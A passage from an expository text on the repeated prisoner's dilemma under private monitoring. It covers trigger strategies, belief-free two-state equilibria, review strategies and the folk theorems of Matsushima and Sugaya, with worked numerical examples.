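Without the lottery, the players get less than the 3 each they would get if they both defected in the first period and then both chose Reward. They also do worse when signals are more accurate. Fewer false alarms make the original plan more attractive against a partner who follows it, so there must be more defectors to keep the two plans equally good. Bhaskar and van Damme proved that in their model no equilibrium comes close to the efficient outcome as errors vanish, unless the signals are sufficiently correlated.

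The punishment is too harsh: a player who defects gains 1 and then loses almost 2, which lowers the payoff from defecting and with it the payoff from the whole equilibrium. Bhaskar and van Damme soften the punishment with a public lottery, which economists call a *sunspot*. In the last row of the table, the players draw a lottery after the first period, and with probability 0.43 they both choose Reward whatever has happened. Otherwise they carry on as before. As errors vanish, a suitable lottery can bring the payoff arbitrarily close to 5, the most that cooperation can give. The players must not learn the result until they have chosen their first-period actions, because a player who knew that defection would be forgiven would defect.

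### Trigger strategies with a doubtful start

Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, constructed the first nearly efficient equilibrium for an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals. At the start, each player randomizes between permanent defection and a trigger strategy with permanent punishment, so each begins in doubt about which strategy the other is playing. The equilibrium requires patient players, accurate signals and a restriction on the payoffs.

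This choice of strategies simplifies the players' beliefs. After any history, a player is either still cooperating under the trigger strategy or defecting for ever. Each player therefore needs to know only the probability μ that its partner is still cooperating, not the partner's full private history. The advantage of continuing with the trigger strategy over defecting for ever rises linearly with μ, so a player prefers to cooperate when μ is above a threshold and to defect when it is below. The players must be indifferent at the start, so the initial probability of cooperation equals the threshold.

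Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, showed how to update μ with Bayes' rule. With independent signals, a player who has cooperated and seen a good signal has the new belief

μ(1 − α)² / [μ(1 − α) + (1 − μ)(1 − β)].

One factor of 1 − α in the numerator is the probability that a cooperating partner produces a good signal. The other is the probability that the partner also saw a good signal, without which it will stop cooperating. After a bad signal the new belief is

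μα(1 − α) / [μα + (1 − μ)β].

Take the standard game with δ = 0.4, α = 0.01 and β = 0.99. The threshold works out at 0.775. A bad signal in the first period gives

0.775 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (0.775 × 0.01 + 0.225 × 0.99) ≈ 0.033,

so the player is about 97 percent sure that its partner will defect next period, and defects too. The last column of the table shows the beliefs of a player who is certain at the start that its partner is using the trigger strategy.

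| What the player has seen | Belief if it starts at 0.775 | Belief if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One good signal | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| A long run of good signals | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| A bad signal in the first period | 0.033 | 0.990 |
| A long run of good signals, then a bad one | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the middle column, the belief is above 0.775 whenever the trigger strategy prescribes cooperation and below it whenever the strategy prescribes defection. In the last column, the strategy fails only after a bad signal in the first period. The player is then still 99 percent sure that its partner will cooperate, so it does not want to punish. A partner who expects this can defect once in the first period without being punished.

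After the first period, even a player who began with complete trust has reason for doubt, because its partner may have had a false alarm and begun to punish. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, explains why the last belief in the table is close to one half. After a long run of good signals, a bad signal has two likely explanations. Either the signal is a false alarm, or the partner had a false alarm one period earlier and is now defecting. Each explanation involves a single error, so the two are about equally likely.

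Once a player starts defecting, it has no reason to cooperate again. Its partner detects the defection with probability 0.99, so even after seeing a good signal, the player believes the chance that its partner is still cooperating is at most about 1 percent.

Bhaskar and Obara extended Sekiguchi's result to every prisoner's dilemma, provided signals are accurate enough. They also specified the best action for every belief that can arise, including beliefs that follow a player's own departures from its strategy. Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, notes that Sekiguchi's argument had settled what a player should do when very confident or very pessimistic, but left unclear what to do for beliefs in between.

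### Too much patience

In this equilibrium each player's average payoff is 0.70 at δ = 0.4 and 0.88 at δ = 0.36. The payoff is higher at the lower δ because a less patient player needs more confidence in its partner before it will cooperate, so the confidence threshold and the probability that each player starts by cooperating both rise to 0.92. Payoffs approach 1 as errors vanish and δ falls toward one third, the minimum needed for cooperation with perfect monitoring.

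More patient players have more to gain from cooperation, so they will cooperate with a more doubtful partner. At δ = 0.9, a player cooperates as long as it believes its partner is at least about 7 percent likely to cooperate. After a long run of good signals, a single bad one still leaves that belief at 49 percent, so the player keeps cooperating and the threat of punishment fails.

Bhaskar and Obara give two remedies, both of which make patient players behave as if they were impatient. In one, a public lottery each period determines whether the players forget the past and start again. At δ = 0.9, they do so with probability 0.56, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.4. The other remedy, which Ellison had used in games between strangers, needs no lottery. The players divide their relationship into separate games, play them in rotation, and ignore in each game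 what happens in the others. With nine games, they play the first in periods 1, 10, 19 and so on, so the discount factor from one round of a game to the next is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

The right mixture of cooperation and defection in these equilibria depends on δ, so each player has to know how patient the other is, an assumption that Cavounidis and colleagues question. The signals must also be accurate. With an error rate of 10 percent, the construction yields a payoff of at most about 0.77 in the standard game, against 0.94 for the best symmetric equilibrium with a public signal of the same accuracy. With an error rate of 1 percent, the figures are about 0.98 and 0.995. One advantage of these equilibria is that the players randomize only once, at the start, and afterwards strictly prefer to follow the strategy.

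In larger groups, Obara points out, a player who thinks one member has begun to defect may want to go on cooperating to keep the others from following. To rule this out, Obara assumes that the probability of any combination of signals depends only on how many errors it contains. A player who sees a bad signal then has reason to think that others have seen one too, and stops cooperating. Sekiguchi applies the construction to a ring of traders, each of whom receives goods from the next. A trader who defects is not punished until defection has spread all the way round the ring, so with n traders δⁿ⁻¹ must exceed g/(1 + g). With g = 0.5, this requires a δ of at least 0.58 for three traders and 0.90 for eleven.

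### Strategies that forget

Almost-public signals can cause problems in longer games, although they caused none in the two-period example. In *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2002) found that the trigger strategy with permanent punishment often stops being an equilibrium when there is even a tiny chance that players see different signals. Equilibria in which behavior depends only on a limited number of past signals remain equilibria.

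Their leading example repeats the prisoner's dilemma from the two-period game. Suppose the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.2 if both defect. If the signal is public, permanent punishment is an equilibrium for δ above 0.59. If each player instead sees a slightly different version of the signal, a player who sees a bad one and begins to defect thinks there is a small chance, say 5 percent, that the other saw a good one and is still cooperating.

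Now suppose that the defecting player sees several good signals in a row. Each is two and a half times as likely when the partner is cooperating as when the partner is defecting. Ignoring further disagreements between the players' signals, four good signals raise the chance that the partner is still cooperating from 5 to 67 percent. Even if the initial chance were one in a million, 16 good signals would raise it to about 70 percent. After enough good signals, the player would rather cooperate again, which breaks the rule of permanent punishment. Closer agreement between the signals makes the necessary run longer and less likely, but with full support a run of any length is possible.

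This failure does not arise if a good signal is more likely when both players defect than when only one does, since good signals then suggest to a defecting player that its partner is defecting too. Mailath and Morris showed in 2006 that richer signals can bring the problem back. If a player can distinguish two kinds of good signal, one of which is more common when the partner is cooperating, a long run of that kind has the same effect as before. Their general result covers strict equilibria whose strategies have a finite number of states and in which early signals can affect behavior indefinitely. With sufficiently rich private signals, none of these remains an equilibrium, however close the monitoring is to public.

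Strategies with *bounded recall*, which depend only on the last L signals, avoid this. With L = 1, for example, a player can cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. With the probabilities above and δ = 0.7, this rule and permanent punishment are both strict equilibria under public monitoring, with payoffs of about 1.73 and 1.62 out of a possible 2. When monitoring becomes almost public, only the first remains an equilibrium. If the players see different signals in one period, they will probably see the same signal in the next and both act on it, so neither has to guess what the other saw long ago. Mailath and Morris proved that every strict public equilibrium with bounded recall remains an equilibrium if the private signals are close enough to a public one.

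A strategy can have unbounded recall even if its punishments have limited length. In Green and Porter's cartel, a low price starts a price war only if no war is under way. During a long run of low prices, whether the firms should be at war in a given week depends on when the first war began, which can be arbitrarily long ago. If two firms disagree about that date, they can keep starting and ending their wars at different times for as long as prices stay low. Mailath and Morris's guarantee therefore does not cover such a cartel once its members read the price even slightly differently.

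How much players lose by restricting themselves to bounded recall is unknown in general. Mailath and Morris cite Cole and Kocherlakota (2005), who found that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma the restriction drastically shrinks the set of payoffs from symmetric public equilibria. Mailath and Morris also had to correct their 2002 folk theorem for monitoring that is both almost public and almost perfect, because the strategies in their proof turned out not to have bounded recall. A weaker theorem still holds for payoffs above what the players get when they all punish one another at once. In the prisoner's dilemma this is the payoff from mutual defection, so the correction excludes no payoffs there.

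## Belief-free equilibria

Sekiguchi's equilibrium works only if each player's confidence in its partner stays on the right side of a threshold after every history. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, each player's plan is optimal whatever its partner has seen, so the player doesn't need such beliefs. The economist Yuval Heller describes this as the most commonly used equilibrium in work on private monitoring. *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Piccione, 2002) used one to prove a partial folk theorem for almost perfect signals. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 2002) then gave a much simpler construction in which each player needs only two states.

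### What the definition requires

In a sequential equilibrium, a player's plan has to be best only on average over its partner's possible histories, and may be a poor reply to some of them. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2005) defines strategies as belief-free if, after every possible pair of private histories, each player's plan for the rest of the game is a best reply to the other's. A player would therefore have no reason to change its plan even if it could see its partner's private history.

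Every belief-free equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, but not every sequential equilibrium is belief-free. In Sekiguchi's equilibrium, for example, a player who defects after an early bad signal would rather cooperate if it knew its partner was still cooperating.

Permanent defection is belief-free, since neither player's actions depend on its history. A belief-free equilibrium with cooperation is harder to build. To deter defection, each player's behavior must depend on its private signals, so a player cooperates after some of its own histories and defects after others. If signals have full support, any of those histories can occur together with the same history of the partner. Both actions must then be best replies to the partner's strategy after that history, so the player is indifferent between them.

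Matsushima's fourth assumption rules out acting on this kind of indifference. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, question whether such behavior survives small private shocks to payoffs.

### The two-state strategy

Each player is in one of two states, Good or Bad. A player in Good cooperates and moves to Bad with probability p after a bad signal. A player in Bad defects and returns to Good with probability q after a good signal. Otherwise the player's state stays the same. Each player randomizes privately, so neither knows the other's state.

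A partner's state determines how it will behave from now on. The aim is to choose p and q so that a player's average payoff is v when its partner is in Good and w when its partner is in Bad, whatever the player does.

Against a partner in Good, the two actions must satisfy

cooperate: v = (1 − δ) + δ[v − αp(v − w)]

defect: v = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[v − βp(v − w)].

A player who cooperates causes a bad signal with probability α. After a bad signal, the partner moves to Bad with probability p, which lowers the player's payoff by v − w. Defecting gains the player g today but raises the probability of a bad signal to β.

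Against a partner in Bad, the equations are

cooperate: w = −(1 − δ)l + δ[w + (1 − α)q(v − w)]

defect: w = δ[w + (1 − β)q(v − w)].

Here a player who cooperates loses l today but is more likely to bring its partner back to Good.

Subtracting one equation from the other in the first pair gives δp(v − w) = (1 − δ)g/(β − α). Substituting this into the first equation gives

v = 1 − αg/(β − α).

The second pair gives δq(v − w) = (1 − δ)l/(β − α), and therefore

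w = (1 − β)l/(β − α).

The payoff v falls short of 1 because of false alarms. The payoff w is above 0 because a partner in Bad sometimes mistakes a defection for cooperation and returns to Good. The two lotteries are

p = (1 − δ)g / [δ(β − α)(v − w)] and q = (1 − δ)l / [δ(β − α)(v − w)].

The construction works if v is greater than w and δ is high enough for p and q to be at most 1. If v were no greater than w, a partner's move to Bad would not punish the other player.

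Since the player is indifferent in every period, whichever state its partner is in, all its strategies give it the same payoff. It is therefore willing to follow the two-state strategy itself, which keeps its partner indifferent too. The equations depend only on the error rates of each player's own signal, not on how the two signals are related, so Ely and Välimäki's theorem covers independent signals, the case in which the trigger strategies failed.

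With perfect signals, v is 1 and w is 0, and the lotteries are p = g(1 − δ)/δ and q = l(1 − δ)/δ. Wolitzky notes that this requires δ to be at least g/(1 + g) and at least l/(1 + l). In the standard game both bounds are one third, the same as the trigger strategy's threshold, which doesn't depend on the loss l. If l were 2, the trigger strategy would still work at one third, but the two-state strategy would need a δ of two thirds, because a partner in Bad has to reward a player for cooperating at a loss. A small amount of noise changes the solution only slightly, so the equilibrium still exists.

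A player's payoff depends on its partner's starting state and not on its own, so the partner can give it any payoff between w and v by choosing the probability of starting in Good. As errors vanish, the two players can reach any pair of payoffs, each between 0 and 1, including very unequal ones.

### The standard game in numbers

In the standard game with α = 0.05, β = 0.95 and δ = 0.9, v is 0.972, w is 0.028, and p and q are both about 0.065. The table shows that the player is indifferent. Today's payoff has a weight of 0.1 and the future a weight of 0.9.

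| Partner's state | Player's action | From today | From the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Cooperate | 0.100 | 0.872 | 0.972 |
| Good | Defect | 0.150 | 0.822 | 0.972 |
| Bad | Cooperate | −0.050 | 0.078 | 0.028 |
| Bad | Defect | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

A partner in the Good state moves to Bad with a probability of only 0.3 percent if the player cooperates and 6.2 percent if the player defects. Even a certain defection would therefore usually go unpunished for some time, but the threat is enough because a partner in Bad tends to stay there.

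The formula for v is the same as the one for the best symmetric payoff with a public signal, so by this measure private signals don't reduce what the players can earn. By contrast, the equilibrium that starts with doubt falls well short of that payoff at an error rate of 10 percent. Patient players also don't need Bhaskar and Obara's lotteries or rotating games. As δ rises, p and q fall, so punishments start less often and last longer.

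Weak signals support less cooperation when they are private than when they are public. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, players with a public signal could get 0.5 each if δ was at least 0.95. The two-state construction fails here because w would have to be 0.9 × 0.5/0.05, or 9, which is far above v. A partner in Bad must reward cooperation, but it sees a good signal 95 percent of the time when the player cooperates and 90 percent of the time when the player defects. Any reward large enough to make cooperation worthwhile would go to defectors almost as often as to cooperators.

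If both kinds of error have the same probability ε, then α = ε and β = 1 − ε, and v is greater than w only if

ε < 1/(2 + g + l).

In the standard game the limit is one third.

| Error rate ε | v | w | Minimum δ | p and q at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.37 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.42 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.56 | 0.139 |
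| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.83 | 0.556 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | none |

At an error rate of one third, a bad signal is still twice as likely after a defection as after cooperation. But a Good partner has so many false alarms, and a Bad one misses so many defections, that a player would do equally well against either. Greater patience doesn't change this, because neither v nor w depends on δ. Players can use signals this poor if they collect many of them before responding to them, as in the review strategies of Matsushima's folk theorem.

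### What the discounted payoff hides

With δ = 0.9, almost all the weight in the payoff falls on the first 50 periods. A payoff of 0.972 therefore suggests that the players nearly always cooperate early on, but their later behavior is very different.

Suppose both players start in Good and their signals are conditionally independent. Each period, each player moves to Bad with probability 0.05 × 0.065, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.65 percent. Mutual cooperation therefore lasts about 153 periods on average.

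Once one player is in Bad, the mismatch is likely to end when either the player in Good notices the defections and moves to Bad, or the player in Bad notices that its partner is cooperating and returns to Good. Each change has a probability of about 6 percent per period. After about nine periods on average, the pair reaches mutual defection or mutual cooperation with equal probability. Mutual defection also lasts about 153 periods, because a player leaves it only after mistaking a defection for cooperation.

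| Periods already played | Both cooperate | Both defect | Expected payoff in the next period | Weight on all remaining periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 83% | 11% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 73% | 21% | 0.76 | 0.00003 |
| 300 | 54% | 40% | 0.57 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Very long run | 47% | 47% | 0.50 | 0 |

In the remaining 5 percent of periods in the last row, one player cooperates while the other defects. After n periods, the expected payoff in the next one is (1 + 0.99346ⁿ)/2. Averaging these payoffs with the discount weights 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ again gives 0.972, so the long-run figures are consistent with the equilibrium payoff.

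More patient players would care about the later periods, but they would also use a different p and q. At δ = 0.99, mutual cooperation lasts about 1,680 periods on average, 11 times as long as at δ = 0.9, but the effective horizon is also 10 times as long. In the very long run, these players too spend as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation.

The equal split depends on g and l being equal and on both kinds of error being equally likely. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, patient players spend about six times as long in mutual cooperation as in mutual defection. At these values, a player in Bad misses 40 percent of defections, so two players defecting against each other soon return to Good.

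Other belief-free equilibria avoid the drift altogether. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, uses a strategy that depends only on the last signal. A player cooperates after a good signal, and after a bad one it defects with some probability r. The arithmetic is simple when g and l are equal, as they are in the standard game. Defecting gains a player 0.5 whatever its partner does, and a partner's defection costs it 1.5 whatever it does itself. The player is indifferent if

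0.5 = δ(β − α) × 1.5r,

which gives r = 0.41 in the example. If both players start by cooperating, each again gets a discounted payoff of 0.972. But now each cooperates in about 97 percent of periods in the long run. A bad signal is six times as likely to start a punishment as in the two-state strategy, but the next good signal ends it.

The two strategies have the same discounted payoff because the expected punishment for a defection is the same. The two-state strategy punishes with a small probability but for a long time. It can also hold a player's payoff down to 0.028, while the lowest payoff a player can expect under the other strategy is 0.82. This is an advantage because a folk theorem requires low payoffs as well as high ones. Shorter punishments are better for sustaining cooperation.

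In both strategies, the probabilities are right for only one value of δ. At δ = 0.9, a player facing a two-state partner that starts in Good gets 0.972 whether it always cooperates or always defects. Without discounting, always cooperating would average 0.925 per period and always defecting 0.075. A player slightly more patient than its partner assumed would therefore want to cooperate in every period, and a slightly less patient one to defect in every period. Cavounidis and colleagues show that players of a prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals defect in every period if their strategies have to be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. The players must also know the error rates precisely, which Compte and Postlewaite (2013), in *Belief free equilibria*, consider somewhat unrealistic.

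### Regimes

In the two-state equilibrium, both actions are optimal for both players in every period. Ely and colleagues allow each player's set of optimal actions to change over time, as long as it does not depend on anyone's private history. They call the pair of sets in a period a *regime*. For example, in one regime the first player is supposed to defect while the second is indifferent between its actions. The players can follow a fixed timetable of regimes or let a public lottery choose one each period, and sufficiently patient players can reach the same payoffs either way.

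Changing regimes lets players reach payoffs above 1. Suppose the first player may defect in some periods without consequences, while the second is supposed to cooperate in every period. The second player gives up 0.5 per period by cooperating. The first player can deter the second from defecting only in periods when the first player's own action depends on its signals, and it can reduce the second player's payoff by at most 1.5 in each. These periods must therefore make up at least a third of the total, and slightly more if the signals are noisy. In the limit, the first player defects freely two thirds of the time and averages 1.33, while the second averages 0.

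No equilibrium can be more unequal than this, since a player never accepts a payoff below 0. The earlier unequal example, with payoffs of 1.1 and 0.7, is well within this limit. Olszewski works through the case of g = l = 1, where the temptation is 1 and the largest punishment is 2, so the first player can defect freely in just under half of the periods.

### How each player keeps the other's account

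Ely and colleagues recover Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's recursive method for belief-free equilibria by having each player's past actions and observations determine the other's continuation payoff. Neither player needs to know its own continuation payoff, because its best action does not depend on it.

Take a proposed range of payoffs for the first player. A payoff in that range qualifies if the second player can choose an action, or a lottery over actions, from those the regime permits it, and a promised payoff for each signal it might see, such that

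- every action the regime permits the first player gives it exactly the payoff in question
- no other action gives it more
- every promised payoff lies in the proposed range.

If all payoffs in both players' ranges qualify, the set is *strongly self-generating*. Any payoff from one range combined with any from the other is then a belief-free equilibrium payoff, because the two ranges depend on different players' behavior. To find the largest such set for a given lottery over regimes, one can start with all feasible payoffs and repeatedly discard those that fail the test.

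Each player needs only two states, Good and Bad, one for each end of its partner's range of continuation payoffs. In the standard game with an error rate of 5 percent, the range runs from 0.028 to 0.972. A player in Good gives its partner a continuation payoff of 0.972 after a good signal and 0.910 after a bad one. It produces the lower payoff by moving to Bad with probability 0.065, since 0.935 × 0.972 + 0.065 × 0.028 is about 0.910. A player in Bad gives its partner 0.028 after a bad signal and 0.090 after a good one.

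The test is simpler for very patient players, because small changes in promised payoffs can outweigh any gain today. Ely and colleagues calculate two numbers for each player in each regime. The upper number is the highest payoff the partner can give the player by choosing an action and imposing fines after some signals, while keeping all the player's permitted actions equally good. The lower number is the lowest payoff the partner can hold the player to if it gives bonuses instead. In the example these are 0.972 and 0.028, so the two-state strategy reaches both limits of its regime.

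The room for incentives is the upper number minus the lower. It may be negative in some periods, but belief-free incentives work only if its average over the regimes the players use is positive for both players. If no combination of regimes achieves this, the only belief-free payoffs are the stage game's Nash equilibrium payoffs and averages of them, except in some unusual games where a player has a dominant action that always gives the same payoff.

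More accurate signals never shrink the set of belief-free payoffs for very patient players. If one signal is a scrambled version of another, these players can achieve any belief-free payoff with the original that they can achieve with the scrambled one.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is special

In the limit as signals become perfect, the upper number is the highest payoff the partner can guarantee the player, whichever permitted action the player takes, and the lower number is the lowest cap the partner can put on the player's payoff, whatever the player does.

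In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets at least 1 if its partner cooperates and at most 0 if its partner defects, whatever the player itself does. When both actions are permitted, incentives can therefore move each player's payoff anywhere between 0, the lowest payoff a player would accept, and 1, the payoff from full cooperation. The players can reach the remaining payoffs in the folk theorem by alternating regimes.

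Few games have actions that reward or punish the other player whatever that player does. Ely and colleagues give an example of a game in which belief-free strategies achieve nothing beyond the stage game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only stage-game equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The row player chooses Top 40 percent of the time, the column player chooses Left 40 percent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 0.2. Both would average 0.5 if the row player always chose Top and the column player alternated between Left and Right. Patient players who see each other's actions can sustain this arrangement.

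Suppose now that both players are free to use both actions. If the column player chooses Left 40 percent of the time, the row player gets at least 0.2 whichever action it takes. With any other probability, one of the row player's actions gives it less than 0.2. The column player also cannot hold the row player's best payoff below 0.2, so it can neither reward nor punish the row player.

With the row player limited to Top, the column player can now give it a payoff of 2 by choosing Left, or hold it to 0.2 by mixing. But against Top, the column player gains 3 by choosing Right instead of Left, and the row player has no second action to make up the difference.

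| What the regime permits | Room for incentives, row player | Room for incentives, column player |
|---|---|---|
| Both players free | 0 | 0 |
| Row player limited to Top | 1.8 | −3 |
| Row player limited to Bottom | 0.8 | −2 |
| Column player limited to Left | −3 | 0.8 |
| Column player limited to Right | −2 | 1.8 |

If both players are limited to one action, the room is 0 for one player and −2 or −3 for the other. The two players' room sums to 0 or less in every regime, so no combination of regimes can make it positive for both. The only belief-free equilibrium payoff is 0.2 for each player, however patient the players are and however accurate their signals.

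Most of Ely and colleagues' other examples are less extreme. In their version of the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The best outcome, 4 each, is a belief-free payoff, but some unequal payoffs that are possible with perfect monitoring are not. When one player gets about 2, the other can get nearly 3.5 with perfect monitoring but no more than 3 in a belief-free equilibrium. The belief-free payoffs cover two thirds of the area that the folk theorem allows.

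In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Olszewski shows that in this game, belief-free equilibria give the players only what they could get from a public lottery over the equilibria of the stage game.

Games with more than two players are also harder to analyze, because one player's payoff depends on several others' private histories, so the range of payoffs for one player cannot be worked out separately from the others'. According to Olszewski, Yuichi Yamamoto approximated full cooperation in games similar to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He also characterized the belief-free payoffs of larger groups when monitoring is almost perfect, but this required a much more complicated construction. Ely and colleagues concluded that a general folk theorem for private monitoring would have to use strategies in which beliefs matter.

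## Folk theorems for private monitoring

The two-state strategy fails when signals are poor, and belief-free equilibria achieve little in many games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Later theorems overcame both limits with strategies that divide the game into long blocks of periods. A player who follows a *review strategy* collects signals over a whole block before deciding whether to punish.

### An employer's quota

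Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied an employer who sees whether each period's work succeeds but not how hard the employee tried. The employer pays a fixed wage for a block of R periods and then compares the number of successes with a quota, which is the number expected from a diligent employee minus a margin for bad luck. If the employee has met the quota, a new block begins on the same terms. If not, both act in their short-run interest during a penalty phase and then start a new block.

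The margin must grow more slowly than the block but faster than the random variation in the count. For example, a margin of R to the power 0.6 is 63 successes in 1,000 periods and 251 in 10,000. It falls from 6.3 to 2.5 percent of the block but rises from at least four standard deviations of the count to at least five. A diligent employee therefore almost never fails a long review, and an employee who nearly always passes must deliver close to the full number of successes. Radner proved that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to any efficient arrangement that both prefer to the one-period equilibrium.

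The employee still doesn't work hard in every period. One who has already met the quota can slack off until the review, and one who has fallen too far behind to meet it gives up. In Radner's game this reduces the employer's payoff only slightly. The problem is worse when two players review each other using public signals, because each knows how its own review is going and may stop cooperating early.

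### Counting bad signals

Private signals can remove this problem. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used review strategies to prove the folk theorem mentioned earlier for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals. The signals can be very uninformative, as long as the players are patient enough given those signals.

Pooling helps even with the weak signals that made the two-state strategy fail, where α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. If each player keeps the same action for a block of 1,000 periods, a player who cooperates causes about 50 bad signals, with a standard deviation of about 7, and one who defects causes about 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. A partner who counts the bad signals can therefore tell cooperation from defection almost perfectly.

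The players can run the two-state strategy on blocks instead of single periods, treating a failed review as a bad signal and a passed review as a good one. Let A be the probability that a cooperator fails and B the probability that a defector fails. The earlier formulas for v and w, a player's payoffs against a partner in Good and in Bad, still apply with A and B in place of α and β.

| Periods in a block | Bad signals allowed | A | B | v | w |
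|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 546 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In the first row, w is greater than v, so the threat fails. The threat works with blocks of 100 periods, and with longer blocks the players get nearly the full payoff from cooperation.

A limit of 75 bad signals in 1,000 periods would separate full cooperation from full defection better than the limit of 60, but it would not deter players from defecting in some of the periods. A player could defect in 250 of them and still pass about 96 percent of the time. To deter even a single defection, the limit has to be close enough to 50 that one more bad signal has a reasonable chance of making the player fail. The limits in the table are the highest that achieve this for very patient players.

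Players must be very patient, because a player who defects at the start of a block gains immediately and is punished only after the block ends. With a limit of 60, the effective horizon must be about 12,000 periods. Lowering the limit to 59 reduces the required horizon to about 1,900 periods but also lowers the payoff to 0.95. If a period is a week, the block lasts 19 years, and the two horizons correspond to interest rates of about 0.4 and 2.8 percent a year.

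### Near the end of a block

Suppose a player could see its partner's count. After 950 of the 1,000 periods, a cooperating player has about a 15 percent chance of having a count of 40 or lower. With a count that low, it could defect in all the remaining periods and still be practically certain to pass. A player whose count had already exceeded 60 would also have no reason to cooperate.

With conditionally independent signals, a player learns nothing about the count from its own signals. It could therefore have planned any late deviation at the start of the block, and the limit already makes such plans unprofitable, so the players have no reason to change course before the review. According to Matsushima, they don't even need to know how accurate each other's signals are.

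If the signals are correlated, a player is again tempted to defect late in a block. Sugaya's 2011 draft, discussed below, compares a block to a year. By November, the player may be able to infer from its own signals that its partner's count is already good enough.

Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, solved this problem for signals that are correlated only through a common shock, such as a boom or a recession that neither firm observes directly. A firm with enough distinguishable sales levels can usually find an event that becomes more likely when its rival cuts prices but is equally likely in a boom and a recession. With two prices and two states of demand, four sales levels are enough. If the firm counts only those events, the rival learns nothing about the count from its own sales. Matsushima concluded that two patient firms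 can sustain full collusion without communicating, contrary to Stigler's emphasis on secret price cuts. However, the firms would need to know very precisely how demand affects their sales to choose the right event.

### More players and other games

*Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* (Yamamoto, 2012) extends the folk theorem for independent signals to prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players. Larger groups have to agree on whom to reward or punish, so Yamamoto reserves some blocks for players to communicate through their actions. The results still hold if the signals are slightly correlated. In most other games, belief-free review strategies achieve only some of the payoffs in the folk theorem.

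Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for general games in 2006, but only for almost perfect signals. The errors must be small enough, and the players patient enough, for the payoffs they want to reach. The theorem allows any finite number of players and actions, as long as the feasible payoffs vary enough for the players to reward and punish each player separately.

In their construction, each player chooses between a generous and a harsh strategy at the start of a block, and both are optimal whatever the others have seen. Within the block, a player's best action can depend on beliefs about what the others have seen, so the players don't need actions that reward or punish a partner regardless of what that partner does. In the two-by-two game where belief-free strategies gave each player a payoff of only 0.2, patient players with accurate enough signals can get close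 to 0.5 each. Hörner and Olszewski proved a similar theorem in 2009 for almost-public signals.

### Sugaya's theorem

The remaining case was a general game with signals that are neither accurate nor nearly public. In 2002 Kandori described it as probably "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory".

Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the folk theorem for two players with almost any private signals, however noisy or correlated. Sufficiently patient players can sustain the folk theorem's payoffs without a public lottery or any outside means of communication. As in Matsushima's theorem, how patient they must be depends on the signals.

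Each player must also have enough different signals. Sugaya's 2011 draft covers any number of players. In a two-player game, it requires each player to have at least as many possible signals as the number of their own actions plus twice the number of their partner's. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs at least six, so a signal that can only be good or bad is not enough. A firm's sales figures would usually provide enough.

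The proof builds on the generous and harsh strategies of Hörner and Olszewski. At the start of each long phase, the players tell each other which strategy they are using. They then go through a fixed number of review rounds, exchanging messages after each, and finally report what they have seen. The number of periods in a round is the square root of the effective horizon, which is 100 when δ = 0.9999. The players communicate only through their actions, so each has to infer the other's messages from its own noisy signals.

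Dividing the phase into rounds addresses the temptation to defect late in the phase. A player keeps to one action within each round while its partner counts good signals. If the count is unusually high in any round, the partner stops counting for the rest of the phase, and the player then does best to defect. The partner sets the later punishment so that the player expects the same payoff whether or not the counting stops, so the player has no reason to try to make it stop. After each round, the partner sends a message about whether it is still counting.

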